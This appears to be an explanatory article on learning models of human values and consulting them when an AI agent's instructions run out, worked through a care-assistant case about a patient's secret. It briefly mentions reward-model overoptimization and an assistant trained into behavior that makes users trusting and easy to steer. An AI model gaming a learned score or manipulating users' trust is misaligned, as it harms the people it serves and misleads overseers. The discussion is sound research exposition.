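# Learning models of human values from data, and using them to guide AI decisions under uncertainty

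## What a value model is and where the idea came from

A value model is a trained model that predicts how people would judge an action or an outcome, and ideally also estimates how likely that prediction is to be right. An AI system can consult one when its instructions do not settle what to do. Value learning is the broader task of inferring what people value from data about their choices, judgments or reasons, instead of specifying it by hand. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) sets out the usual motive, which is that systems optimize whatever their builders can measure. A system that maximizes clicks or watch time, which are easy to measure, can work against wellbeing and autonomy, which are hard to measure.

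Researchers have not agreed on what "values" means here. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, roughly define values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% did not specify which group of people they meant. The figure for preferences is partly due to the sampling, since the team collected papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training AI on people's preferences. The sampling is less likely to explain the missing definitions, although two readers of the same paper agreed only about three times in four on whether it contained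 one.

### The consultation loop

Suppose an AI care assistant looks after an elderly man at home. It learns that he has stopped taking his medicine and doesn't want his daughter to know. Its instructions don't cover this situation.

Researchers in machine ethics have worked with cases like this for years. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a "Medication Dilemma" in which a resident postpones a robot's reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. In Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson's contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his autonomy favors pouring it, but the duty to prevent harm favors refusing. The Andersons add that the choice is settled if the patient's doctor has told the robot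 to contact her when he starts to drink heavily. The robot then doesn't need a value model. The case of the man with the secret is harder because nobody has given the robot such an instruction.

The assistant describes the situation and its options to the value model, which returns a prediction of how people would judge each option and a confidence level for that prediction. The assistant then acts, asks a person, or holds back. The confidence level is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the judgments it predicts with 80% probability should turn out as predicted.

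Recent work on AI agents treats asking and holding back as skills in their own right. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines abstention as a calibrated decision to refuse, ask for clarification or otherwise withhold a critical action when going ahead would be incorrect, harmful or unjustified given what the agent knows. This is harder for an agent than for a chatbot that answers questions, because the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started work, and many actions are irreversible. The care assistant faces both problems, since it may discover the untouched pills halfway through tidying the kitchen, and it cannot take back what it tells the daughter.

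*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent pauses. The agent blocks its own next step without giving up the task, then seeks clarification, runs a limited check or hands the matter to someone else. It also records what was missing and how it responded. In this framework, the agent pauses when a specific condition is unmet, for example because an input or authorization is missing, and not merely because its confidence is low. A value model would add another trigger, a prediction that people would object or disagree with each other, but this is a vaguer basis for a rule.

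An agent also needs more than a value model's predictions to make a decision. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes moral evaluation, which compares the options on everything morally relevant, moral assessment, which sorts them into permissible and impermissible, and the decision, which picks one and carries it out. A value model helps with the evaluation. Its designers still have to specify how bad a predicted judgment must be before the agent rules an option out, and what the agent should do if it rules out every option.

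### What the agent can be unsure of

Some of the assistant's uncertainty is about facts. It doesn't know whether a doctor told the man to stop taking this medicine, or whether stopping it is dangerous within days. A call to the pharmacist might answer both questions.

Knowing all the facts would not settle what people value. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she may eat out. A value model can have two kinds of uncertainty about values. One is ignorance, which more data would remove; for example, the model may have been trained on few cases about medical secrets. The other is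 disagreement, a lasting difference between people's judgments that can be measured with more data but not removed.

Then somebody has to decide whose values count. The candidates include the man, his daughter, his doctors, other patients and the general public. Seth Baum (2020) calls this the question of standing. He argues that designers who want an AI to follow the views of society cannot avoid it, because society has no single aggregate ethical view. The designers must also choose how to measure people's views and how to combine them. Combining them requires an aggregation rule, which turns several people's or theories' evaluations into one choice. Baum and Slavkovik agree, and add that a system that learns from people's feedback still contains these choices but makes them harder to see. Standing differs in kind from the other uncertainties because designers must make a moral choice about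 which group to ask before they collect any data, even though a model can predict what a given group would say about standing.

The distinction matters because an agent should respond differently in each case. Decision theory has long-established results on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, to be weighed against the time and effort of learning it. Those results assume that the agent's values are settled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends them to agents that are unsure of their own values, and proves that under broad conditions pausing to refine those values has strictly positive expected utility. This gives the assistant a reason to learn more about what people care about, as well as a reason to ring the pharmacist. The theorem doesn't address standing, since it concerns an agent refining its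 own values.

### Reward models and written principles

The most similar model in common use is the reward model, a value model that developers reduce to one score per output and use as the target when they train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect preferences from raters, the people whose judgments serve as data, and fit a reward model to them. Then they adjust the language model so that its text scores well. In the simplest version, developers stop using the reward model at that point. What it learned remains as tendencies in the language model, and nobody can query the reward model during a case to find out how many people would object.

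The contrast in timing is not sharp, though. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, finds that rewards have been studied most for training, but it also covers uses after training. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) includes systems that score the intermediate steps of an answer and use the scores to decide whether to call a more powerful model. This is close to the consultation loop, except that the system consults a model instead of a person.

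The more lasting difference is in the output. A single score cannot distinguish an option that everybody finds tolerable from one that half of people admire and half find appalling, and that distinction is most of the information an agent needs when deciding whether to ask someone. Training a model hard against a learned score also invites overoptimization, in which the score rises so high that it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. A value model that the agent only consults should suffer less from this, but the problem would return if the agent searched through thousands of plans for the one the value model rates highest.

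Developers can also write principles down, as Anthropic does in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Only 9% of the papers that Smart and colleagues read took principles as the basis of values, which seems low given that anyone can read a written principle and object to it. Principles are less helpful when they conflict. "Respect his privacy" and "protect him from harm" both apply to the man and his medicine, but neither specifies how much weight it should get. The Andersons want to resolve such conflicts with an ethical principle that the machine learns, which is somewhere between a rulebook and a value model. A value model proper judges the particular case directly, but its verdict comes without a reason that the man or his daughter could dispute.

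### From Dewey to moral prediction

The idea began with a problem about hypothetical, very capable machines. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built by reinforcement learning has the goal of maximizing its expected reward, that no human shares this goal, and that such agents would therefore often work at cross-purposes to people. Dewey's alternative was a "value learner". It starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores every way that events could unfold, and a probability for each function. As it acts and observes, it updates the probabilities. It chooses the action with the highest value of

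Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | action) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h)

where h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and U is one of the utility functions. The inner sum scores a history under every utility function and weights each score by how probable that function would be in the light of the history. The outer sum weights the histories by how likely the action makes them. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can carry a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Because the weights are those that would hold after the new evidence has come in, actions that reveal what the owner wants can pay off.

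No computer could carry out this sum over every possible future. The value learning entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, compares the agent to AIXI, another uncomputable theoretical ideal. The larger problem is the term P(U | h), because Dewey's agent can learn an unknown utility function only if its designers first specify what counts as evidence about it. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* examines the version in which the evidence is labeled training data and lists open problems with it.

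Irving and Askell described asking people a large number of questions about what they want, training a model of their values on the answers, and optimizing the AI system to do well by that model. They doubted that anyone could write out the rules instead, because people often judge a case well without being able to state the rule behind their judgment, and because values are entangled with facts. For example, a system must be able to recognize gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and they cited commercial classifiers that got gender wrong for 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

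"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" splits the task into three subproblems: finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data in a way that fits the definition, and finding algorithms that learn reliably from the data and generalize. It leaves the algorithms to others and focuses on problems with the people who supply the data. Their answers depend on how they are asked, and the paper suggests that "Do you prefer A or B?" would often get worse answers than the same question with an argument attached. It also predicts that some disagreement would survive any amount of reflection, and describes inaction as the usual safe fallback. The proposed scheme still uses the learned values as a target for optimization, so it is closer to a reward model than to something an agent consults.

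*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes more clearly how an agent could consult a value model. It introduced ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that models able to predict such judgments could eventually "regularize" agents, helping them select good actions from bad ones while they pursued their ordinary goals. An artificial conscience is a value model built into an agent to make it less likely to take actions the model classifies as wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted systems to detect when people would substantially disagree and to use that in deciding what to do next, which leads to the idea of asking a person instead of relying on a prediction.

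### The case in numbers

Suppose the care assistant's developers survey people about the man and his medicine and find that sixty percent put privacy first and forty percent put safety first. Each group rates the three things the assistant could do, with positive numbers for good and negative for bad.

| Action | Privacy first (60%) | Safety first (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | −10 | +10 | −2 |
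| Keep the secret | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Persuade him to tell her himself | +2 | +1 | +1.6 |

The expected value of an action is the average of its ratings, with each rating weighted by its probability or, here, by the share of people who hold it. Telling the daughter comes to 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, keeping the secret to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5, and persuading him to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Persuading him has the highest expected value although neither group ranks it first. The privacy group prefers keeping the secret and the safety group prefers telling, but each group gives the other's first choice a very low rating.

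This is Dewey's inner sum with two utility functions in the pool and the facts held fixed, but the weights mean something different. In Dewey's formula they are the agent's degrees of belief about which utility function is right, whereas in the table they are headcounts. Somebody convinced that the safety group is correct would not change their mind on learning that it is outnumbered. The calculation also assumes that both groups use the same scale, so that a −20 from one is twice as bad as a −10 from the other. MacAskill and colleagues, who weigh moral theories by one's confidence in them, defend a version of this calculation as the default and depart from it when the theories do not provide numbers that can sensibly be averaged.

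If we accept the ratings, persuading stays the best option as long as the privacy group makes up between about 43% and 87.5% of the people whose values count, so a rough survey would be enough. The result is more sensitive to who those people are. If the developers had surveyed only relatives of elderly patients, and 60% of them had put safety first, telling the daughter would score +2, persuading +1.4 and keeping the secret −10. The assistant would then tell her, and collecting more data from either population would not settle which one the developers should have surveyed.

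## Which values the model should encode

In the care assistant's case, the privacy group rated telling the daughter −10. A rater could have meant that they would hate to be treated this way, that breaking a confidence is wrong, or that contacting relatives is not a care assistant's role. These answer different questions, and developers have to choose the question before they collect data. There are five main candidates in the literature for what a value model should predict.

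| Target | What developers might record in the man's case |
|---|---|
| Preferences | He leaves the pills untouched and says he doesn't want his daughter to know |
| Informed preferences | What he says once a pharmacist has explained the risk and he has had a few days to think |
| Judgments of right and wrong | "Telling the daughter is wrong" |
| Norms for a role | "A good care assistant doesn't pass on a secret unless life is in danger", if patients and relatives could both accept it |
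| Considerations | "Can I help him stay in charge of his own treatment?" |

### Preferences

Preferences are the simplest thing to record, because someone only has to choose one option over another or say which they would choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. It argues that this can reduce a complex, culturally situated concept to a choice between two options. It also raises the concern that replacing human raters with synthetic data and AI judges will remove ways for people to contest the values a model ends up with.

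There are good reasons to use preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that behavior is data an AI can get, that it lets a system react in real time, and that economists have long studied how to use it. Using preferences also spares designers from deciding what is good for somebody else. Even Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), whose critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that review builds on, accept preferences for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

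Outside such tasks, choices are hard to interpret. The man may have left his pills untouched because he dislikes the side effects, believes he is cured, or forgot. More observation is of limited help, because many combinations of desires and mistakes produce the same behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias toward simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically choose what they like least.

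Preferences can also be a bad guide even when the AI has read them correctly. Gabriel notes that people want things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. People also adapt their preferences to what they think they can get. An old man who has learned to expect little from his carers may say he is content with very little.

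More fundamentally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that "preference" is a thin concept. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason, and the ranking could reflect a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of what the chatbot should do.

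Some preferences are also incomplete. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, and experiments have found incomplete preferences in real people. An indifferent person would take whichever option came with an extra £10, but a person who can't rank the options might still be unable to choose. A survey that forces a choice can't distinguish these two people, because its data would show both choosing each option about half the time.

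### Preferences after information and reflection

One repair is to record what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. The person chose A, but their volition was for B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is should hand over B. Likewise, if the man stopped taking his medicine because he wrongly blamed it for a fall, an assistant that respects his choice without correcting his mistake isn't helping him.

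Correcting the facts is easier than reflecting on the values themselves. For that reflection, philosophers often turn to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for the state people reach when they repeatedly compare their judgments about cases with their general principles and revise whichever they trust less until the two fit. A rater might believe that medical secrets belong to the patient, notice that they would still want to know if their own father stopped taking insulin, and narrow the principle. Developers could use the judgments people hold after this process as data, and could collect at least a few per person, because real people can do the exercise.

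*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) went much further and proposed what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and, as LessWrong summarizes it, find the desires that converge. The proposal is attractive because the AI would not be stuck with the moral errors of the time when it was built. But the target is a prediction about idealized people who will never exist, so no rater can supply data on it and nobody can check whether the model got it right. The proposal also gives little guidance where the desires fail to converge.

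Information does not remove bad aims, either. Gabriel recalls Hume's point that someone who is fully informed and reasons soundly can still have any aim, including harming themselves or others. A relative who wants control of the old man's money would pursue it more effectively if better informed.

The result of reflection may also depend on the path it takes. In the comments on the forum post *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests that a person who hears convincing moral argument A but not B will end up with different considered goals from someone who hears B but not A. Another hopes this is rare for the things people care about most, as long as nobody is steering them. If it is common, designers who choose which arguments people hear also partly choose their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes of value, such as slow drift or adaptation to an oppressive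 environment, leave a person no better informed than before, so the standard of informed preference doesn't determine whether to use the person's earlier or later values.

These objections have little force against the modest version, in which someone explains the facts to the man and asks him again. They get stronger as the extrapolation gets longer, because more of the answer then comes from the designers' theory of reflection instead of from him.

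### Judgments of right and wrong

People also judge that some of the things they want are wrong. In Gabriel's example, stealing may be in my interest, but I am not entitled to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues' ETHICS dataset records such verdicts. For example, it labels pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground "unacceptable". Verdicts can express limits such as rights, which protect a person however much others would gain from violating them. They can also cover animals, future people and the natural world, which a record of what the people present want could easily miss.

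*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes datasets of this kind for concentrating on simple scenarios with clear answers, which makes them hard to apply to the morally ambiguous questions people bring to chatbots. Whether to tell the daughter the man's secret is one such question. If raters could only answer "right" or "wrong", most of the privacy group would presumably call telling her wrong, and most of the safety group would call keeping the secret wrong. The labels would not show that the privacy group's objection was a −10 and the safety group's a −20.

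A verdict also leaves out the rater's reasons, which determine how the rater would judge other cases. One rater thinks it is wrong to tell the man's secret because he asked for secrecy, and another because he would stop confiding in anybody. If he had never asked, the first rater would change their verdict, but the second might not.

Majorities can also be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments of harm will almost certainly discriminate in that way. They suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

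### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the model learn what a system in a particular role should do. They argue that raters of language models already answer this question, although developers describe the answers as preferences. Raters are asked which response is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater who personally enjoys a rude answer can still mark it down. The ratings are therefore evidence about the standards for a good assistant. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch those standards, a good assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants, does not pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, leaves room for the person's values to change without manipulating them, and may refuse a request to harm others.

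They add that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from agreement among the people they bind. The case for it is largely practical, since people who will never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may still agree on what a care robot is allowed to do with medical information, and they can set different rules for a self-driving car. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI that supports human flourishing, draws on this argument and proposes that the documents governing each model should justify the standards for its role through fair deliberation.

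Real negotiation is slow and expensive. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI approximate the agreement people would reach, using a cheap method such as a rule in ordinary cases and a costly one such as a simulated negotiation in unusual or high-stakes cases. In their formalization, the agent picks the method m with the highest expected value of

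Π<sub>i</sub> Δu<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) − C(m, x<sub>m</sub>)

where x<sub>m</sub> is the arrangement that the method arrives at, Δu<sub>i</sub> is what person i gains from it compared with no cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method. The gains are multiplied together, so an arrangement that leaves one person with almost nothing scores poorly however much the others gain.

To illustrate the trade-off, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases for AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. In half of the cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved; in the other half, it would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. Models told to follow rules did well on the second half and badly on the first. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that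 chose their own method produced an intermediate amount and were still fairly accurate. These results are good evidence that a prompt can make a model reason in a contractualist way, but weak evidence that such reasoning is correct, because the researchers wrote the answer key and treated the contractualist solution as correct in the hard cases.

The man's case shows that gains "compared with no cooperation" depend on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the privacy group and the safety group bargain over what the assistant should do. Persuading him to tell his daughter himself is the only option that both groups rate above zero, so they should agree on it if zero is the starting point. But if the assistant keeps the secret by default, the privacy group has no reason to agree, because it rates secrecy at +5 and persuasion at only +2. If the assistant tells the daughter by default, the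 safety group would lose 9 by accepting persuasion. The formula takes the starting point as given, so somebody has to decide what a fair one is. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest centering a modified version of the approach on impartial deliberation, which would shift the argument from bargaining positions to reasons.

Agreed norms also have to be interpreted. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial share of preference-labeling data, the stated principles conflict or do not favor one answer over another. Patients and relatives might likewise agree that a care assistant should respect privacy and prevent harm without having agreed on what it should do in this man's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that where people have made no agreement, a system can follow the one they would hypothetically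 make. This is reasonable, but it means that a model again has to predict the norm.

### The considerations behind a choice

Klingefjord and colleagues want to record what people attend to when they choose. They start with a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If you are picking a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend, you might check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something you want to honor or cherish, while opening hours are just a condition for getting dinner. They cite formal work by the philosopher Ruth Chang and others that shows how preferences could be calculated from a set of such values.

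The definition excludes much of what people usually call values. When Anthropic and its partners asked the public for principles for a chatbot, the statements people agreed on included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Single words such as "freedom" are not much better, since they hardly constrain an answer. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a Christian girl who asks a chatbot about abortion. They would replace "freedom" with a question like whether the chatbot can help her find actions that affirm her autonomy, and "tradition" with whether it can help her find people with more life experience to talk to. One answer could do both, so people on opposite sides of a policy may have compatible considerations, which a record of their preferences would hide.

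In the man's case, a rater who values privacy might consider whether he stays in charge of his treatment, while one who values safety might consider whether the people who love him get a chance to help. Persuading him to tell his daughter himself leaves him in charge and gives her that chance, which explains why neither group rated it badly.

But considerations alone don't specify a decision. If he refuses to tell her, the two considerations conflict, and the list contains no weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human choice in three steps: people evaluate the options under each consideration, weigh the evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. A list of considerations covers only the first step, while a preference records the outcome of the last. Klingefjord and colleagues' interview procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, partly addresses the missing weights by asking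 people which of two values is wiser in a given context. However, some psychologists think the reasons people give are often justifications they find afterward. If so, an interview may record how people like to explain themselves rather than how they decided.

The role norm seems the best fit for a model that an agent consults, because the assistant needs to know what an assistant in its position should do. The other four can serve as evidence about that. A good care assistant should surely respect the man's own informed preference, among other things, and the considerations help to show why a norm holds and where it stops applying.

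### From familiar cases to new ones

Whichever target developers choose, they can collect data on only a small share of the cases an agent will meet. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never made a choice that shows this. Correlations across a population can sometimes help predict such preferences, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will like a band they have never heard. These correlations are less reliable in highly personal circumstances, and they don't exist for outcomes without precedent. The problem also grows with what an AI can do, since a system that only picks the next song needs to predict only preferences about songs.

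De Font-Reaulx's proposal starts from the fact that people make such predictions easily. Anyone can guess that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he presumably values his health. Many values are instrumental, meaning that a person holds them because of what they lead to, and others are final, meaning that the person values the thing for itself. If a model learns the final values and the person's beliefs about what leads to what, it can compute the rest:

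V(o) = r(o) + Σ<sub>i</sub> Impact(o, x<sub>i</sub>)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and the sum runs over the further outcomes x<sub>i</sub> that o affects. In the simple version, the impact on x is the difference o makes to the probability of x, multiplied by how much better x is than its absence. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth (−10) × (0.05 − 0.20) = +1.5 to her, although she puts no value on vaccination itself. A system that sees her get the shot can also work backward and infer that she wants to avoid the flu. If it represented her values with a single utility score, it might instead conclude that she simply likes being vaccinated.

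The man's wish for secrecy could generalize in either way, and his request, "Don't tell my daughter," doesn't show which. If he fears that his daughter would move him into a nursing home, the wish is instrumental, and he might be glad for a nurse to know, or for his daughter to know once she has promised to let him stay. If he values privacy about his body for its own sake, neither follows.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the proposal but no test of it. The formula uses the person's beliefs, including false ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, which is the earlier question about informed preferences. The formula also needs a source for r(o). Whether it is wrong to comfort a man with dementia by imitating his dead wife's voice does not obviously depend on the consequences, and old data may contain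 no similar case.

New technology can also split a concept that seemed clear when developers collected the data. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of consent. At training time, consent means that the user explicitly approves. Later, the assistant becomes part of people's lives and they approve things because they trust it. They trust it partly because its training favored behavior that makes users trusting and easy to assist. Explicit approval is then no longer the same as unmanipulated approval, and the old labels cannot be used to distinguish them. This is a problem for the option that has looked best so far, since an assistant that persuades the man to tell his daughter may be relying on that kind of trust.

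### The gap between "is" and "ought"

A more basic objection applies to every target and to any amount of data. Hume observed that facts alone cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Records of what people choose, say or judge are facts about people, so they cannot by themselves establish what an AI should do. Spizzirri gives the example of a person comparing two outputs. The person's choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the AI's future behavior, and the record would look the same in each case. Gabriel similarly concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken.

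One reply is to assume a moral framework and use the data only to fill in its details. For example, a designer might assume that the AI should serve a person's utility function, then estimate that function from the person's behavior. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment disguised as a modeling choice, and that the assumption is false if liberty, mercy and loyalty can't be measured on a common scale.

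The answer is right about utility functions but proves less than it seems to. Hume observed that the argument needs at least one moral premise, and designers are free to state one and defend it. For example, they could start from the premise that a care assistant should act as patients and relatives could all accept. Data about what those people could accept would then bear on what the assistant should do. Predicting judgments with a value model doesn't involve moving from "is" to "ought", but the agent's designers make that move when they have the agent act on the predictions.

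Gabriel also replies that any AI will have to work with beliefs about value, since nobody can load value itself into a machine. There are reasons to respect a community's moral beliefs even if no moral facts underlie them, he argues, because shared beliefs help people cooperate. This supports a presumption in favor of what people think, but it doesn't help much when a community's shared belief is cruel.

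The missing premise depends on why raters' judgments are supposed to matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves, in which case the "ought" comes from the designers. They may provide evidence about some moral or social fact, which requires the premise that their judgments track it. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the broader population. In this third role, a surprising verdict is a decision rather than a measurement error, but the raters need a credible claim to represent that population, which a few hundred contractors hired for their availability don't obviously have.

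### Whose values count

After the developers surveyed elderly patients' relatives, most of whom put safety first, the care assistant's choice changed from persuading the man to telling his daughter. A moral answer to the question of whose values count would establish who is right. Somebody might argue that the man's body and secrets are his own, so the relatives' views don't matter, however many relatives there are. If so, the developers should not have averaged the two groups' values.

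Gabriel gives two reasons against building AI on an answer of this kind. First, every leading moral theory, at least in the Western traditions, either has some strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undetermined. Second, even someone who had found the true theory would be unlikely to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel notes that spreading one's confidence over several moral theories doesn't solve the second problem, since other people will spread theirs differently.

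Gabriel considers three political answers, each meant to choose values fairly while people still disagree about them. One is to find principles that people already share for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate. Rights against interference have wide support but leave many choices open, and rights to goods such as health care give more guidance with less support. A survey of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converge on five principles, including privacy and preventing harm, but differ substantially over what those principles mean. The codes also had little input from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

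Another option is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be the patient or the daughter would probably want a rule that protects ordinary secrets but makes an exception when a life is in danger. The last option is to combine people's views using a fair voting or aggregation rule.

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, later argued that familiar targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete and have the wrong kind of justification, because they ignore the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. Principles produced by a fair process would meet that need. Current practice falls short of this. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examined crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback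 and written constitutions, and concluded that on controversial moral questions none of these methods gives sufficient reason to think its output is correct or makes that output politically legitimate. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that technical design alone cannot solve this problem, and that institutions have to determine whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and how the people it affects can contest the result.

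The political answer still contains moral commitments, because it assumes that people are free and equal and depends on some view about who belongs in the process. But the man has to accept less than he would under a moral theory. A council of patients, relatives and clinicians could adopt a rule about medical secrets before the assistant enters his home, and the assistant could explain the rule to him on the first day. He might think the rule mistaken and still accept that the council was entitled to make it. He would also know what the assistant might do with a secret before he told it one.

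## Collecting people's judgments about cases

Once the care assistant's developers have decided whose judgments a value model should predict, they have to collect those judgments. They choose cases, word a question, pick a scale for the answers, recruit raters, and decide whether to keep each rater's answer or merge the answers into one. Developers who store separate ratings can still average them later, but if they store only the average, nobody can recover how many people objected.

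### The main datasets

The best-known collection of moral verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in 2018. It showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and asked what the car should do, for example whether to hit a pedestrian or sacrifice its passengers. The ETHICS dataset consists of everyday cases, most of which Hendrycks and colleagues paid online workers to write. Jiang and colleagues (2021) combined part of ETHICS with several other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a model that gives short moral verdicts such as "it's rude".

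Other datasets record what people think of a chatbot's replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people talk to 21 language models and rate their replies. At Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters choose among four replies. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) had many raters judge whether each chatbot conversation was safe.

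| Dataset | Size | Raters | Raters per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | About 40 million decisions | Website visitors from 233 countries and territories | Many, but self-selected |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | English speakers in the US, Canada and Britain | Several, merged into one label |
| Commonsense Norm Bank (Delphi) | 1.7 million judgments | Mostly US online workers | One label per example |
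| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 people from 75 countries | One |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| DICES (larger part) | 990 conversations | 119 people in the US and India | About 52 |

### Cases and options

Many ETHICS cases come in near-identical pairs, so that a model has to notice the detail that matters. For example, Eric sees a man running toward the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Another part of the dataset covers excuses. If someone asks you to walk their dog, you can reasonably refuse because the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk theirs. The labels assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it. This convention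 is sensible for testing basic moral knowledge, but an agent also has to notice when circumstances are not ordinary.

The Moral Machine's dilemmas are harder but less realistic. Visitors knew exactly who would die and had only two options. Researchers have since fitted models to their answers, but such data don't show when a machine should stop and ask.

The options a survey offers can matter as much as the case it describes. Suppose the developers' survey had left out the option of persuading the man to tell the daughter himself, and had asked only whether the assistant should tell her or keep the secret. The privacy group, with 60% of the respondents, would have chosen secrecy. A model trained on the majority answer would then have learned to keep the secret, which has the lowest expected value of the three actions.

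Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in chatbot data. Developers usually sample candidate replies from language models, whose replies resemble each other. The researchers showed replies selected to express different values to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, and had 21 models answer the same prompts. They compared people and models on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but the models' English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

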